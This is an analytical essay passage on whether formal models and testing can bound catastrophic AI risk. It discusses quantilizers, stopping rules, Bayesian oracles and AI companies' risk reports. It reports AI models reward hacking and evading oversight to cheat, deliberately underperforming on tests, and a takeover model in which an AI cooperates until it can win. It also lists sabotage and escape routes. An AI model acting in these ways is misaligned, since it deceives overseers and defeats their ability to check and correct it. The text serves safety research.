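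The jump from minor misbehaviour to serious harm is harder to study. The online research post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. On other tasks, where it could cheat only by causing significant harm, its rate of cheating rose from 28% to 78%. Training it to cheat where nobody was watching also raised the rate at which it evaded oversight in order to cheat, from 23% to 50%. So a habit learned at low stakes can carry over to higher ones. If the rate had stayed at 28%, there would have been some reason to treat minor cheating as a separate problem. However, the researchers deliberately trained the model to cheat, and even the high-stakes tasks were only tests.

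Some people think no such experiment can tell us much. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to a 2022 essay on AI takeover, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, and they have some mice to experiment on. Cotra thinks the aliens would do better to reason from what they already believe. Cotra thought the AI models of the time lacked the creativity and the understanding of their own situation to please their evaluators as a deliberate strategy.

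Today's models are a better substitute for future AI than mice are for humans. AISI saw some of them consider in writing whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway. But however clever the tested models become, they will still differ from that future AI in their chance of taking over. In Saklakov's model of takeover, an AI with a poor chance of success cooperates and one with a good chance attacks, even if they have the same goals, so tests on systems that couldn't win would show only cooperation.

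Cotra describes evidence that would be persuasive. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red objects. They would then choose training that seems to reward using that ability, but correctly predict that the model will do something else specific, such as approaching purple objects. If they could do this repeatedly in different areas, they would understand how training departs from producing whatever earns the most reward. EleutherAI's result with Qwen wouldn't qualify, because it surprised the people who found it.

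An extrapolation can also fail because it tracks the wrong quantity. In the railway yard with 20 switches, a researcher who plotted average true utility would see it rise and then stay almost level for a long time, and would expect no trouble. Counting crashes instead would show that the odds of a crash grow tenfold with every 23 units of power, so the researcher could predict that a crash would become more likely than not at a power of about 132. But crashes are very rare at first, and the researcher would need to know to count them.

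### The dispute over nuclear deterrence

Rational deterrence theory holds, roughly, that a state won't attack if it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack. The theory's most important application was to war between nuclear powers, which nobody could observe. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars who studied international crises in detail found leaders who misread or ignored threats, and many of these scholars concluded that the theory was wrong.

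Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989) that crises are a biased sample, because when deterrence works there is no crisis to study. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 disputes the defender makes a credible threat, and the other side attacks in 5% of them. In the remaining 100 there is no credible threat, and the other side attacks in 40%. Credible threats make an attack one-eighth as likely. Yet 45 of the 85 attacks follow a credible threat, so a historian who studied only attacks would think threats hardly matter.

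Achen and Snidal also argued that deterrence theory is about what leaders do, not how they think, so evidence of muddled thinking doesn't refute it. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that the theory described decision-makers and environments that don't exist. They later reviewed a well-known list of attempts at deterrence and rejected most of the cases, often because they found no sign that the supposed attacker had ever meant to attack. Both the successes and the failures of deterrence are therefore hard to count.

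Ten years later the argument was about formal models in general. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt complained that recent formal work on security was logically consistent but not very original, and was seldom tested. Frank Zagare answered that consistency has to come first, using deterrence as his example. If nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides, a rational state would never carry out a threat to start one, and a rational enemy would know that, so the threat should not deter. People had relied on deterrence theory for years without resolving this contradiction. Robert Powell defended modelling as a process in which evidence against a model helps researchers decide which assumption to change. Zagare gives a good reason to build models before there are any data, but Walt's complaint still applies to modellers who never look for data.

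Case studies and declassified records can test a theory's assumptions about the people in it. In 1992, former Soviet officials revealed that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons during the missile crisis of 1962. American leaders hadn't known this when they considered invading the island. A model in which each side knows what weapons the other has is therefore wrong about that crisis. We can't learn from the archives whether there would have been a war if nobody had had nuclear weapons.

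AI companies' internal records could be used in the same way, for example to find out whether managers who shortened a safety test were worried about a rival or thought the test was useless. But the warning about biased samples applies here too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list proves that such incidents happen, but it can't show how often they happen or what prevents them, because it leaves out the occasions when agents behaved well.

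AI researchers can start the same system from the same point thousands of times and count the runs in which nothing goes wrong, as Gray Swan and AISI do. This gives them a large advantage over students of deterrence, who could not rerun the Cuban missile crisis. But nobody can rerun a race between companies or governments either, so models of competition are about as hard to check as deterrence theory was.

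### Credible worlds

Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) sets a more relaxed standard. According to Sugden, economists often build an imaginary place and invite us to notice that it resembles ours, rather than starting from a real place and simplifying it. The economist Thomas Schelling, for example, put pieces of two colours on a board and moved any piece that had too few neighbours of its own colour. The board usually ends up sharply divided by colour, even if every piece would be content in a local minority. Although no real city is a board of squares, a city could work this way, just as the events in a realistic novel could have happened. If such mild preferences divide imaginary cities, they may divide real ones too.

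This is a sensible standard for showing that something is possible. The game between two armed neighbours meets it, since most people can easily imagine two such states. The market in which an AI can kill everyone without losing anything is harder to believe in.

Credibility is too low a standard for judging how likely a catastrophe is. Schelling's checkerboard model offers an explanation of segregation in real cities, which can be compared with other explanations. A model of an AI catastrophe has no such event to explain, so it can be judged only by whether its world seems credible, and people disagree about that largely because they already disagree about AI. For example, a world where a powerful agent maximises a fixed score looks realistic to some researchers but not to others, such as Rohin Shah.

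Sugden also thinks that robustness analysis can't help us draw conclusions about the world from a model, because it only compares models with one another. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that this takes the idea of a model as a separate world too literally. They see a model as an aid to reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a way to check that the reasoning is reliable. On this view, we can assess each assumption separately instead of deciding whether a whole imaginary world is believable. For the proxy theorems, experiments with language models support the assumption that optimisation exploits errors in an objective, but they provide almost no evidence that a single agent could reallocate everything people value.

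## Can models bound a risk they cannot predict?

An investor who never puts more than 5% of a fund into one company can't predict which company will fail, but knows that no single failure can cost the fund more than 5%. This limit is a bound, and it holds whenever its assumptions do. Unlike a forecast, a bound can be useful without getting the future roughly right, but only if somebody can verify its assumptions. The investor can do this easily by checking the accounts. But the bound doesn't cover many companies failing together, and that is harder to rule out.

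### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability that the person would take each one. It ranks these actions by its proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

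Discarding the other actions makes the remaining ones more likely, but never more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Suppose every action has a hidden cost of zero or more, which the proxy ignores. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted set.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe. With *q* = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million risk in the trusted set, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand.

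The railway yard with 20 switches has almost exactly these numbers. One of its 1,048,576 settings causes a crash, and the proxy wrongly ranks that setting first. Let the trusted set be all the settings, each equally likely.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a crash | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted set itself) | 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 520,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 |
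| 0.0001 | 1 in 105 | 0.89 |
| Only the top setting | Certain | 0 |

The bound holds even if nobody knows which setting is dangerous, so it covers unforeseen strategies, provided they are as rare in the trusted set as people assume. The table also shows that a smaller *q* isn't always worth having. The agent gets nearly all the benefit at *q* = 0.5, and lowering *q* further adds risk for little extra benefit.

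*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* names quantilizers as an example of the designs its theorems support. Developers already use something close to a quantilizer when they keep the best of *n* answers from a language model, because no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was under the original model. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is a practical way to build a quantilizer for anyone who trusts the original model. But with 60,000 answers, the largest number that Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried, a risk of one in a million per answer could rise to 6%.

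A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, which is stricter than penalising the average change. Under the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied, a model could start giving a very rare, very high-scoring answer once in 100,000 replies and be penalised very little. If that answer's original probability was one in a billion billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in ten million billion. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent maximising a weighted mix of its proxy and imitation tends to settle on a single action, with no limit on the hidden harm that action could do.

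### When the guarantee is worth little

The bound depends on how risky the trusted set is. At the junction with two switches, one setting in four causes a crash, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 crashes the trains half the time. If the trusted set has a risk of 2% and *q* is 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 200%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A risk of one in a million is also hard to verify. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a catastrophe, all typical of how people will use the system later.

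Small risks also add up. An agent with a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster with each decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1% for the trusted set.

Quantilizing each step separately weakens the bound for plans with several steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs five actions in a row, and each has a 1% chance in the trusted set. A person would carry out the whole plan by chance once in ten billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.01 might take all five actions with certainty. Quantilizing whole plans again limits the increase in a plan's probability to a factor of 100. It also makes the agent less useful, because a brilliant plan that a person would think of once in a billion attempts can come up no more than once in ten million.

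The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the requirement that hidden costs are never negative. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the trusted set has any guarantee. Suppose 1% of trusted actions do hidden harm worth 1,000, another 1% do hidden good worth 1,000, and the rest do neither. The trusted set has no hidden cost on average, but if the proxy ranks the harmful actions first, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks only those and loses 1,000 every time. *When to use quantilization* treats arbitrarily good or bad hidden effects as the appropriate assumption for a fully autonomous AI, since its actions could have complicated effects far into the future.

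Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the trusted set. In one of them, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward. Agents that simply maximised the proxy did badly on all three tasks (the robot leaned over and fell), and quantilizers did better. Imitating people did somewhat better still on two of the three. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, although the theory gave no guarantee there. The only task with a guarantee was video pinball, where the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits losses but doesn't guarantee gains, but they make it a poor guide to when quantilizers are worth using.

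### Stopping in time

Designers can also stop the optimisation early instead of restricting the actions. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. In a Markov decision problem, a policy's expected reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy can therefore be pictured as a point in space, and each reward function as the direction in which that reward rises fastest. As training increases the proxy reward, the policy moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the set of achievable points, where it has to turn and move along the edge.

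Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true one. True reward keeps rising as long as φ + θ is below 90°, so the rule is to stop once φ exceeds 90° − θ.

In the large railway yard, the single wrong score puts the two directions about 0.22° apart, so training stops when the angle φ passes 89.78°. Training starts with all settings equally likely and first removes the mediocre ones, which raises true utility. After that, it can improve the proxy only by shifting probability onto the crash. That shift has an angle of 89.98°, which is past the limit, so training stops with the chance of a crash at about 2.3 in a million.

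This is an excellent result for a designer who knows θ. A designer who thought the angle was only 0.01° would have carried on and crashed the trains. One who overestimated it might have stopped too early, because the rule guards against the worst direction within θ even if the true one is harmless. Unlike a quantilizer, the stopping rule does not need a safe set of actions, but it does need information about how wrong the proxy is.

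### Listening to the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the chance of harm from each action an AI proposes. A separate system keeps a set of theories about how the world works and updates the weight on each theory as data arrive. It blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives the action too high a chance of harm.

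We don't know which theory is true, but the true one rarely loses nearly all its weight. If it starts with weight *w*, the probability that its weight ever drops below δ*w* is at most δ, for any δ between 0 and 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those with weight δ*w* or more, and the real chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate those theories give.

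| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89.9% | 1 in a million |
| B | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 in 2 |

Averaging over the theories gives a chance of harm of about 0.06%. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of at least 10%. If the guarantee may fail 10% of the time, the cutoff is 1%, which excludes theory C, and the bound is one in 1,000. Reducing the allowed failure rate to 1% lowers the cutoff to 0.1%, so theory C is included and the bound rises to one in two. A designer who wants more certainty therefore gets a system that blocks more actions, many of them harmless.

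The bound assumes that the true theory is in the set and somebody knows a minimum for its starting weight. A set that contains every possible computer program is more likely to include the true theory, but that theory's starting weight may be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less, and then almost any theory counts as plausible. Nobody can compute the exact weights for such a set. A neural network could estimate them, but the bound would fail if the network overlooked a theory like C.

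### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Instead of ruling failure out, the proof can put an upper limit on its probability.

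For the railway yard, the world model would describe how trains and switches move, and the specification would be that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The verifier would prove that no command the AI can send leads to a collision. The proof would cover all million settings, including the one that random tests would probably miss.

The main objection is that the proof applies only to the model. It doesn't rule out a real collision caused by a cracked rail or by somebody moving a switch by hand. Similarly, a proof about a program doesn't rule out a row hammer attack, which exploits the memory chips.

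Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow a switch anywhere from two to ten seconds to move, rather than exactly four, and the proof then covers every case in that range. The system can also check whether events stay within the model's limits. If a switch takes eleven seconds, a simple backup takes over and stops the trains.

This reply works well for a railway, because stopping is safe and a slow switch gives some warning. It is weaker for an AI that designs drugs or advises a government, where the first observation to contradict the model might be the disaster itself. The specification is also much harder to write. "No two trains on the same track" is a short rule about physical positions, but nobody has a comparable rule for "no serious harm to people". AI systems can now write very long computer-checked proofs, so the verifier may turn out to be easier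 to build than the specification or the model.

### Lower bounds on the work

The bounds so far are upper limits on harm. Nayebi has also proved lower limits on the effort that alignment takes. He models alignment as a conversation in which *N* agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree, with high probability, about *M* objectives. The agents can start with different beliefs. Even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, in the worst case they must exchange at least about *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the disagreement they will accept.

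With 1,000 objectives, one person, one AI and an ε of 0.01, that comes to roughly 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. This is trivial, but the requirement becomes serious when the objectives may depend on every one of *D* states of the world. For many natural ways of communicating, the minimum rises to about *MN*²*D* bits. Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling can need about *MN*e^*D* steps. The next table applies these formulas to one objective, one person and one AI in charge of a railway yard, again ignoring constants.

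| Switches | States *D* | Bits, unlimited computing power | Steps, limited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 110 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 3 × 10¹¹¹ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 million | about 10 to the power of 455,000 |

In the worst case, eight switches already require more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. That case assumes that rare states matter and that knowing about one state reveals nothing about the others. Engineers safely run larger yards every day because, in a real yard, a single rule about shared track covers every setting. Nayebi therefore doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives and testing the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

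One commenter suggested that language models' training data might easily supply most of the information, since 30 trillion word fragments contain something like 10¹⁵ bits. Nayebi replied that the minimum applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed but pointed out that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both points are right, and both could also be made about the information bound of Marklund and colleagues.

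A lower bound on effort can show that no method will align an AI with every human value in every state with a feasible amount of effort. To derive a lower bound on catastrophic risk from this, we would still have to show that partial alignment leads to catastrophe.

### What AI companies published in 2026

In practice, companies have relied on judgement. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models as of 15 July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as low.

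The 2026 report has the outline of a formal bound. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online commentary, explains that the report lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, and escaping from the company's computers. The report then divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment people have already seen, unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly the likelihood of the misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would do and the likelihood that the safeguards would miss it. But the report rates most of these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so they can't be multiplied.

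Adding numbers would expose a problem with the structure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is badly misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 1% chance that the safeguards would then miss what it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.01%. But both figures depend on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this claim is false, and that both figures rise to 50% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1.3%, more than a hundred times as high, because everything can fail at once, as with the investor's companies.

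Testing can't easily settle whether Claim 1 is true. In principle, three million tasks without an incident would support an upper limit on the risk of one in a million per task. That limit would double if monitors noticed only half of all incidents, and the test would support no limit if the model hid exactly the incidents that mattered. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more often than researchers think, and may deliberately underperform on them.

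The error can go in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. Bounding a risk also requires knowing how far a test result could be from the truth.

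Outside reviewers have been more cautious than Anthropic. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

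The argument from limited capabilities comes closer to a bound than any other in this exchange. An AI that can't carry out any catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals, so nobody has to measure those goals or estimate how flawed its objective is. The argument assumes only that testers have found out what the model can do and that they have considered every plan that matters. The first assumption can fail if the model deliberately underperforms. The commentary's author was dissatisfied with Anthropic's case for the second, and thought it amounted to having tried hard to think of other routes and found none.

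A formal bound would have had the same gaps, because mathematics can't show that a list of dangers is complete or that an AI model performed as well as it could in a test. But it would have given reviewers something more specific to dispute, such as the 5% in the example above, and shown how much the bound changes if that figure is wrong. At present, reviewers can accept a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

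A bound would be especially useful for judging when the argument from limited capabilities will stop working. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With an explicit bound, a reviewer could work out which capability would have to improve, and by how much, before a rating of "low" was no longer justified.
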